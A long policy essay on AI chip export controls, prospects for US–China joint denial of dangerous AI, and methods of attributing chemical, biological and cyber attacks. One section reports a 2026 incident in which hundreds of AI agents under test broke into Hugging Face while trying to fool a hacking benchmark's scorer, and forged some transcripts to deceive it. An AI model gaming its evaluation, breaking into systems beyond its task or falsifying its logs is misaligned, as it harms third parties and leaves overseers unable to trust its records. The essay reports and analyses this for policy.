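Attackers need chips to run a model, whether they download it, steal it or train it themselves. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to the fissile material in nuclear weapons. The United States has rewritten its rules on selling them several times since January 2025, nearly always with China in mind, though it would need China as a partner to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and third states. Such rules can slow a third state that wants to train a frontier model, but they can do very little to stop a small group from running one downloaded copy.

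### What fits in one server

A model with a trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2 from 2025, takes up about 500 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter. A common type of server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in all, so it can hold the model and have about 140 gigabytes left for the text being processed. Renting such a server cost roughly $20 an hour in 2025. Hobbyists have also run models of this size, slowly, on two Apple desktop computers.

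Training the model takes far more computing. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying the parameters in use by the tokens of training text, then by six. If the model uses 32 billion parameters at a time and learns from 15 trillion tokens, close to what Moonshot reported for Kimi K2, training takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, one eight-chip server would need more than 28 years, while a thousand such servers would need about ten days. Training a frontier model takes much more computing than this.

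Running many copies falls in between. If each AI agent needed 5 gigabytes of the spare memory, one server could run 28 agents at once, and 5,000 agents would need about 180 servers.

American rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limits below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, and from the law firm Morrison Foerster's account of the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

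| | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip server | 127,000 | 8 |
| Data centre's service to Chinese companies before a licence is necessary (2026 rule) | 12 million | 760 |
| One buyer's yearly purchases without a licence (2025 rule) | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Most countries' total up to the end of 2027 (2025 rule) | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One vetted company's chips in one country in 2027 (2025 rule) | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

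Even the lowest of these limits is about 95 times the capacity of the server in the example.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week in office, was the closest the United States has come to a worldwide non-proliferation system for AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, wanted to keep advanced AI from "malicious state and non-state actors" and warned that models could help non-experts make biological weapons.

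The rule divided the world into three tiers. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Officials would still normally refuse licences for exports to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule capped the total that each remaining country could buy, and a country could double its cap by promising the US government that it would protect the chips. Companies that passed a security review could install far more, although the bureau set their limits about a year behind what it expected a frontier model's training to require. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

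The rule legally applied to everyone, but in practice it was mainly about China, because the bureau's chief worry about third countries was that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries there. The heaviest new burden fell on the roughly 150 countries in the middle tier. The rule would hardly have hindered a terrorist group, since a buyer in one of those countries could get about 1,700 H100s a year by signing a certificate, and open-weight models were exempt.

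The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration began withdrawing it, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. American companies and partner governments had protested against the rule. The formal repeal came only in November 2026 and also removed the control on model weights, the part of the rule that dealt most directly with copying.

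### Deals with partners and sales to China

Instead of using caps, the Trump administration negotiated with individual countries. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Although the permissions legally applied only to the two companies, in effect they rewarded countries for keeping American chips away from China. G42 had already begun to phase out Chinese equipment to reassure Washington.

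The administration then loosened the restrictions on China itself. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese buyers could buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test a sample before export. The presumption of denial still applied to Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

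The H200 rule targets China in law, but it mostly helps Chinese commercial buyers. In effect, Washington allowed chip sales in exchange for customer checks inside Chinese data centres, which joint denial would need. The Chinese buyer has to check its cloud customers, and the exporter has to list any remote users from eight places, including Iran, North Korea and Russia.

The checks depend on buyers being what they claim to be. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary that favours stricter rules, reports that *The New York Times* found the Commerce Department had approved sales to New Matrix, a Chinese company whose registered address was empty. The case resembles A. Q. Khan's use of front companies to trade in nuclear technology.

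It is also unclear how much trade there has been. The same commentary reports that officials approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both can be true, because a licence doesn't oblige anyone to buy.

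### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them abroad, because the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as outside its export rules since 2009, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI computing power.

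The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule also caused confusion about licences. Quartz (2026) reports that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, without licences in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 the Commerce Department clarified that they had needed licences all along. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that this requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never suspended the requirement.

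The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Sites that share work over a network count as one. Data centres that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

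The rule legally covers data centres everywhere, but in practice it targets Chinese AI companies and puts most of the paperwork on five third states and their businesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions, and does not mention terrorists or criminals. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. Washington could threaten a country that let terrorists rent chips with the same penalties, but the rule does not do so.

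Rental is still largely uncontrolled, because the licence covers the chips and depends on what their supplier knows. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department require licences for rental too. The commentary that reports the New Matrix case recommends that the Senate pass the bill and add a missing requirement that cloud companies verify their customers.

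### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Smuggling can't be measured precisely, but US prosecutions also suggest the trade is large. Since Trump returned to office, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over chips worth billions of dollars, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026).

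Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, received Nvidia shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 on suspicion that chips were going elsewhere. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for sales records, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. American agents and Singaporean officers then inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

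The case drew wide attention in November 2026 because of a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The two American departments then published their timeline but announced no charges against Megaspeed. Singapore's police found no offence but gave Alice Huang a warning and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that Megaspeed's chips reached China. However, the controls can work slowly, as Nvidia kept selling to the company until about a year after the investigation began.

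All this evidence concerns smuggling to China. Terrorists have little reason to smuggle chips in bulk, and if networks can move hundreds of thousands of chips past American officials, they could certainly move eight for a terrorist group. Smuggling does matter for third states, because a government that wants a few thousand chips for a secret AI programme could hire the same dealers, as Libya once hired Khan's network.

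### Checking where chips are and who uses them

Export officers can visit a data centre, but there are far too many chips for them to check each one. Location verification would let them check remotely. A trusted computer sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the computer measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets a valid reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km of the computer and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away.

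An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer unless someone extracts its key and puts a copy in Singapore. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software for this purpose. The method would have helped in a case like Megaspeed's by letting investigators check where the chips were. It provides no information about customers who rent a chip from abroad while the chip stays where it is supposed to be.

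Other proposals would build limits into the hardware. A chip could stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a digital permit, which would let a supplier disable stolen chips. Researchers at RAND have also described chips that could exchange data at high speed only with a small fixed group of others. This would obstruct large training runs but would not hinder the small group in the example, because eight chips in one server could still work together. Chips also cannot distinguish calculations for designing a vaccine from those for designing a weapon.

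Customer checks by cloud companies come closer to addressing terrorist access. A company can verify a customer's identity and owners, refuse anonymous payment and keep records. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers. But checks that covered a single server would have to apply to customers who rent eight chips rather than 760, which would bring in universities, hospitals and thousands of small businesses. This illustrates Toner's objection. A terrorist with a respectable front company might still pass, though the records could help investigators after an attack.

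### Could the United States and China control chips together?

China Books Review's essay on Mythos recommends that the United States and China declare a joint interest in denying non-state actors the most dangerous AI capabilities, partly through stronger safeguards in hardware. It also predicts that Washington will tighten its chip controls on China and that Beijing will see this as breaking the truce Trump and Xi reached in Busan in October 2025. Its proposal would therefore have China help build controls while the United States uses similar ones against it. The two governments have so far kept chips out of their AI talks. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, American officials said Trump would not raise Nvidia (Stan 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

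In a joint arrangement modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the United States and China would tell each other about large chip sales to third states. The United States would have to reveal which foreign armies and intelligence services were buying American chips, and China would have to reveal how many chips Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips, could spare for export. That figure would also show how well American controls on chipmaking equipment were working. The two countries could report only the sales they refused, which would reveal much less, but A. Q. Khan's buyers got past a system of that kind.

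Huawei's exports could give China a reason to take part in chip controls, though probably not yet a strong one. Press reports in 2025 described Huawei offering small batches of chips to buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia, while Chinese customers needed most of what it made. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are many years behind, although he has an interest in saying so. As long as Huawei exports little, American controls on third states work fairly well without Chinese help, so Washington has little reason to offer Beijing much in return for it. If Huawei becomes a large exporter, buyers refused by Washington will be able to turn to China, and American controls will achieve much less on their own. But Beijing would then have a market to protect and might see shared rules as a way to keep Huawei out of it. The best time to agree on rules may therefore be before Huawei has many foreign customers.

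The United States has so far tried to suppress the use of Huawei's chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office retracted the remarks a day later. China seems unlikely to help supervise a chip market from which the United States wants to exclude it.

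Beijing has more specific reasons to distrust location checks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Location checks could show an adversary where China does its most important computing, and in a crisis the adversary could use the ability to disable stolen chips as a weapon. The checks would also expose smuggling, and could catch people whom the Chinese government is helping, since China's Ministry of State Security has reportedly made evading American controls on AI technology a national priority.

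The two governments could exempt chips in China and apply the checks only in third states, to Huawei's products as well as Nvidia's. This would remove the risk to Chinese data centres, but not the conflict over smuggling. If a chip in Malaysia stopped responding to the checks, someone would most likely have taken it to China. The system would therefore mostly detect chips smuggled to Chinese companies rather than chips held by terrorists, unless Washington let China buy enough chips openly to make smuggling unprofitable.

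Checks on cloud customers are easier to separate from the two powers' rivalry. Each country could require its own companies to verify foreign customers under a common standard, without giving up any of its own chips or telling the other where any chips were. But the two governments would still have to agree on which customers to forbid, and they never agreed on who counts as a terrorist.

### Would controls lock developing countries out?

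The Diffusion Rule's top tier contained no country in Africa or Latin America. The basic cap allowed a middle-tier country about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, while Elon Musk's xAI had put 100,000 in a single Memphis data centre in 2024. The rule of November 2026 is narrower but also unequal. An American company can bring advanced chips into Malaysia without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports, whereas a Malaysian company needs a licence to buy the same chips for use there. Critics can reasonably ask whether this unequal treatment keeps dangerous AI from anyone or just protects American cloud companies from competition. Many governments had a similar suspicion about the NPT, although that treaty at least recognized their right to civilian nuclear technology.

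The Bureau of Industry and Security anticipated some of this in its 2025 rule, which left people everywhere free to use American models over the internet and to download open-weight ones. The rule also exempted chip purchases too small for frontier training. A country could raise its cap by making security promises, and its companies could qualify for many more chips. Few countries were planning to train a frontier model anyway.

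These replies are fair about the use of AI but weaker about independence. The export order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, and a country without its own chips has no substitute. Open-weight models are a better safeguard, though a hospital system serving millions of people needs many servers to run one. The exemption for open weights also weakens the security case for the caps, because the models a small group would use remain available.

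National quotas on AI chips are unnecessary for stopping terrorists. A limit of 50,000 chips per country would not stop a group that needs only eight, and checks on individual customers could address that risk without limiting how many chips a country buys. Quotas make sense only for restricting states, and the two suppliers, the United States and China, would have to offer those states something in return, such as guaranteed sales to any country that accepts inspections of its data centres. Even then, some governments would object more to a joint arrangement than to the present American rules, because a country that Washington refuses can now ask Huawei, and may get better terms from both suppliers by doing so. It would lose that option if the United States and China agreed on whom to refuse.

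## Joint investigation of who carried out an attack

Some attackers will get past any controls on models and chips, and their victims will want to know who was responsible. Attribution means establishing this to a standard others will accept. In 2015 the United States and Russia created a joint body to attribute chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed Islamic State for two attacks and the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for four. Russia vetoed the body's renewal in 2017.

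Attribution helps joint denial partly by deterring suppliers. Suppose a state expects to gain 10 by secretly helping a terrorist group, and to lose 200 if others trace the help back to it. A chance of exposure above 5% should deter it. Attribution can also keep a government from blaming its rival for a terrorist attack. Xiao and colleagues warn that as AI systems become more autonomous, governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. Either government could use the new incident channel to deny involvement, but the other would need some way to check the denial.

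### Three questions

Investigators have to establish what the attacker used, who made it and who ordered the attack. Identifying the maker may not reveal who ordered the attack, because the two can be in different countries. Russian military hackers, for example, used the Chinese model Qwen against Ukraine.

| | Chemical or nuclear | Biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker use? | Residue at the site | Genetic sequences from victims | Malware and logs |
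| Who made it? | Impurities or isotopes that match a known stock | Mutations or design habits that match a laboratory | Reused code, rented servers, AI companies' records |
| Who ordered the attack? | Flight records, witnesses, intercepted messages | Laboratory access records, witnesses, intercepted messages | Payments, informants, spying on the attacker's network |

Nuclear material contains a lot of information about its maker. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on the reactor and on how long the fuel was in it. Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, so the amount of americium shows when someone last purified the plutonium. But investigators need a sample for comparison, and governments keep the composition of their weapons material secret, as Russia did at Degelen Mountain. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism's guidance on nuclear forensics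 did not solve this problem.

### The Joint Investigative Mechanism in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under a deal between the United States and Russia, and gave up the stockpile it had declared. Reports of chlorine attacks soon followed. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had a fact-finding mission in Syria that could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it.

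In August 2015 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to create a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia's ambassador said the body would help answer the open question of who had used the weapons (United Nations, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015), Establishing Mechanism to Identify Perpetrators*, 2015). China's ambassador also supported it but insisted on respect for Syrian sovereignty. Each power may have expected the findings to embarrass the other side.

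The six attributions appear in *Chemical and biological security threats*, a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. One of the two attributions to Islamic State concerned a mustard gas attack in the village of Umm Hawsh in September 2016. The attackers had used mortar shells with a range of one to two kilometres, and only Islamic State and the Kurdish-led forces it was fighting were that close. The shells had come from the direction of Islamic State's positions.

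The most important case was the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, which killed about 100 people. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) treated who made the sarin and who released it as separate questions. The OPCW had kept samples of DF, an ingredient of sarin, when it removed Syria's stockpile in 2014. A laboratory found the same impurity, phosphorus hexafluoride, in all five stockpile samples it tested and in samples from the town. This impurity, which distillation doesn't remove, forms when the manufacturer uses hydrogen fluoride, a chemical that is dangerous to handle. Two other kinds of chemical marker pointed to the Syrian stock.

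Somebody could have stolen the ingredient, so the investigators looked separately at how the sarin reached the town. Experts judged that a heavy object moving at high speed, most likely an aerial bomb, had made the crater. A filler cap in the crater matched Syrian chemical bombs, and a Syrian aircraft had been close to the town at the time of the attack.

The evidence also had gaps. A group linked to al-Qaida controlled the town, and the investigators never visited it. Someone had filled the crater with concrete, and nobody had recorded who handled the bomb fragments. Hospital records listed 57 patients as admitted before the attack, and the investigators did not establish whether this reflected staging or poor record-keeping in the chaos. The conclusion that Syria was responsible was still well founded, because the chemical evidence and the crater evidence did not depend on each other or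 on the hospital records.

Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the UN passed on their report. Sanders-Zakre (2017), in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*, notes that Russia left open the possibility of changing its position after seeing the results. The investigators blamed Syria, and Russia vetoed another extension on 16 November. The next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the mandate by 30 days and ask for ideas on improving the investigators' methods. The UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2017) records the Russian ambassador calling the Khan Shaykhun investigation "fictitious" and demanding that the Council first fix the mechanism's "fundamental shortcomings". China abstained on the Japanese proposal. Egypt voted for it, but also wanted investigators to visit the sites.

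### The OPCW's own team

In June 2018, two-thirds of the OPCW's voting members approved a new Investigation and Identification Team, as Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* recounts. No country has a veto in the OPCW. In its first report, in April 2020, the team blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks and one chlorine attack on the town of Ltamenah. The team has investigated more than one side, and has also blamed Islamic State for a mustard attack. In 2021, the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

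The team could not enter Syria until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities then gave it full access, according to its fifth report, OPCW (2026). The report finds "reasonable grounds" to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. A criminal court would require stronger proof, and the finding came more than nine years after the attack. Majority voting had removed the veto over the investigation, but the suspected government could still keep investigators out. A majority in the OPCW also can't impose UN sanctions. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks.

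### Tracing a biological attack

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators, killing five people and sickening 17 others. The letters praised Allah, and some officials suspected Iraq. Scientists soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which American laboratories used for research. They then noticed that some colonies grown from the spores looked unusual, and found the mutations that caused this.

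The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the strain and tested them for four of these mutations. Eight samples had all four, and all eight traced back to one flask at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. But more than 100 people could have used the flask. Investigators settled on the scientist who looked after it, Bruce Ivins, largely through ordinary detective work on his working hours and emails. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not show definitively where the spores came from. The inquiry took years, even though the FBI could enter almost any laboratory it wanted.

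The design of an engineered pathogen may reveal who designed it, because laboratories tend to reuse the same genetic parts and methods. Ethan Alley and colleagues trained software on engineered DNA from more than 1,300 laboratories and reported in 2020 that it identified the correct laboratory 70% of the time. The winners of a public competition improved on this by about ten percentage points.

These figures apply to laboratories that had already deposited their designs in a public collection, which a secret weapons laboratory would not do. If the collection included only a quarter of the laboratories that might carry out an attack, software that identified those laboratories correctly 80% of the time would name the culprit in at most 20% of cases. An attacker could also copy another laboratory's design to frame it, or use a natural pathogen, which has no designer. The software is therefore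 more useful for deciding where to look than for proving guilt.

Governments would also need someone they trust to collect the samples. Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, who can do so without a Security Council vote. His inspectors confirmed in 2013 that someone had used sarin near Damascus, but their mandate did not let them say who. No one has yet tested the mechanism on a biological attack, and the inspectors need the host country's consent to enter.

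Governments can also use a request for an investigation to make an accusation. In November 2022 Russia asked the Security Council for a commission to investigate its claims that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work. Washington called the claims disinformation. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against.

### Access in the COVID-19 inquiry

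The search for the origin of COVID-19, which few people think was an attack, shows how hard it is to investigate an outbreak inside a great power. International experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) spent four weeks in Wuhan in early 2021, including two in quarantine, and wrote a joint report with Chinese scientists. The report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the idea needed more investigation and that the team had had trouble getting raw data.

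The leader of the international team, Peter Ben Embarek, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterpart had agreed to include the laboratory theory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. In July 2021 China rejected a second phase that would have included audits of Wuhan laboratories. Chinese officials called instead for an investigation of Fort Detrick.

In June 2025 a WHO advisory group found that most of the available evidence on the origin of Covid-19 favoured a natural spillover from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied hundreds of early genetic sequences or details of the work and safety conditions at laboratories in Wuhan. Governments may withhold records out of pride or habit, so China's refusal doesn't show that an accident happened. Without the missing information, American intelligence agencies have reached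 different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. After a deliberate release, two nuclear powers could argue over the same kind of missing records.

### Tracing a cyber attack

Cyber investigators start with the attacker's infrastructure, such as rented servers and the accounts used to pay for them. They compare the malware with earlier samples and look at the hours the hackers worked. The most convincing evidence often comes from intelligence, for example when an agency already has access to the attacker's network.

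Hackers can fake much of the evidence that investigators use to identify them. In April 2015 a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamic State propaganda. Investigators traced the attack to hackers working for Russian military intelligence. At the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware that disrupted the organizers' network contained data typical of North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that this data did not match the rest of the program, so someone had probably copied it in. American prosecutors later charged Russian officers with the attack.

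Governments often withhold their best evidence because publishing it could show the target how to block their access. When the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, it published only a summary of its evidence, and many specialists were unconvinced. The New York Times later reported that American intelligence agencies had had access to North Korean networks for years.

When states use criminal hackers, even identifying the hackers correctly may not show who ordered the attack. Western governments say that Volt Typhoon, which broke into the networks of American power and water companies, works for the Chinese state. In 2024 China's national computer virus centre linked it to a ransomware gang instead. A joint US–China investigation would have to decide between claims like these.

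### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had ordered the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which included some impossible tasks, and were looking for ways to fool its automated scorer.

For several days, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had broken in. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked whether it had been affected. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face already had. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, OpenAI could have denied involvement in good faith for a week, and Beijing would have had little reason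 to believe it.

OpenAI's records later allowed an unusually full reconstruction of the attack. Two researchers from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at the company. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and from about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They could tell which agent found the first working Hugging Face login and which first ran its own code on the company's servers. They could also read the agents' motives, which a human hacker's logs would not contain.

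The agents had learned to forge some of these records. One method let an agent appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such forgeries. *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the agents forged logs to cover their tracks. Wijk and colleagues, however, found that the agents meant to deceive the scorer and gave no sign of trying to fool people. The forgeries the researchers found were small, obvious tests that did little to hinder the investigation, although better forgeries might have escaped notice.

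The investigators had bigger problems than forgery. Some activity was missing, and there was far too much text to read, so they relied on AI agents that made mistakes. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. They say they noted any important removals, and OpenAI gave them more data when they asked. But a company suspected of helping a foreign government might be less cooperative.

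### Hosted and open models as evidence

A company that hosts a model can keep a record of who opened an account, how they paid, what they asked and what the model answered. Anthropic could describe the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 because the hackers had used its service. These records can also clear a suspect. If an attack seemed to come from Chinese AI agents, the Chinese company hosting them could show that a thief had used a stolen account.

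If the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, no AI company will have account records or conversation logs to give investigators. Investigators may still find traces on the victim's network or billing records for rented chips. Identifying the model would help little, because anyone could have downloaded it.

Open models are useful to investigators too. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept stolen passwords from leaving the company, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Companies that host models could avoid blocking investigators by approving them in advance.

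### Designs for joint work

Agreeing on laboratories beforehand is probably the easiest step. The OPCW sends samples to laboratories that must pass regular tests, and both the United States and China have such laboratories. The two governments could choose laboratories for biological samples in the same way, before either knows whom the results will embarrass. They would also need material for comparison, like the Syrian samples the OPCW had kept.

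The equivalent for AI would be a duty to preserve logs and a copy of the model after an incident. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the outside investigators could not test it. Companies could also publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of their logs every day. Altering a log later would change its fingerprint, and outsiders would notice. The fingerprints would not expose entries that were false from the start, like those the OpenAI agents forged.

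Governments can share some evidence without revealing how they got it if the other side can check it independently, as the Americans could with Brezhnev's warning about the Kalahari test site. For example, a government could pass on the address of a server that hackers had used and let the other side examine the server. If both governments had lists of such addresses, they could use a cryptographic method called private set intersection to find the entries they had in common without revealing the others. But either government could add its own spies' servers to its list to find out whether the other had discovered them. A neutral organization that limited and recorded the comparisons would make this harder.

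AI companies may be able to share more than intelligence agencies can, because account records don't expose spies. Sharing them could still compromise customers' privacy. Before the September talks, Washington suggested that American and Chinese laboratories exchange information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to the Reuters report.

Investigators also need the freedom to publish without either government's approval, which the scientists in Wuhan did not have. Their mandate should not depend on renewal by a country they might blame. A standing team within a large organization would meet both conditions if closing the team required a majority of members. Washington and Beijing might reject such a team because neither could block its findings or close it alone.

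They might accept a narrower team that established what an attacker had used and who had made it, and left governments to decide who had ordered the attack. Such a team could have shown that the anthrax in the 2001 letters was an American laboratory strain, which weakened the case against Iraq. Its findings would not have settled who was responsible for the attack at Khan Shaykhun, because the origin of the sarin did not prove who had dropped it.

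Publication rules cannot force a government to open a laboratory or a company's logs, but the team could publish a list of everything it asked to see and whether the government agreed. Any refusal would then be public, though a government with nothing to hide might still refuse.

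## The US–China talks on AI, 2024–2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither had published a joint rule for keeping dangerous models from terrorists or criminals, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced one in May.

### From Geneva to Busan

The US and Chinese governments recognized the need for official talks on AI in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

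The US delegation was a team of technical experts led by the White House and the State Department. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation through its department for North America and Oceania, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialized channel on AI risk. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

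In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries reached before 2026, and neither had to concede anything to reach it. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government already meant to follow the policy, so they negotiated when and where to announce it.

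The Geneva talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. In October 2025 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and called for more cooperation on AI, according to Zheng Lefeng's essay in the collection that Chan opened. Official AI talks resumed almost a year later.

### The protocol announced in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. During the visit, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". His statement was the clearest official promise so far that the two countries would work together to keep dangerous AI from others.

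Nobody has published such a protocol. The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Officials may have drafted something in private, but in November Bessent still said that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices", so they had probably not agreed on any.

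In the same May interview, carried by TechCentral, Bessent said he did not think China would be discussing AI if it were ahead. He may be partly right, since the country that is behind learns more from exchanging information. But China also went to Geneva in 2024, and it has other reasons to talk, including its wish to reopen discussion of American export controls. Bessent also had to defend the talks at home, where presenting them as a product of American strength helps. If his explanation is correct, Beijing will lose interest as its models catch up. A joint rule would matter most at that point, because an attacker could then get equally good models from either country.

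Bessent added that Washington would put "US best practices, US values" into AI and "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official would find it hard to agree to that. Russia ended the Nunn–Lugar agreement with the United States partly because it felt like the junior partner.

Washington has a further motive to talk. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials told the South China Morning Post the talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This also gives Beijing a good reason to send diplomats instead of engineers.

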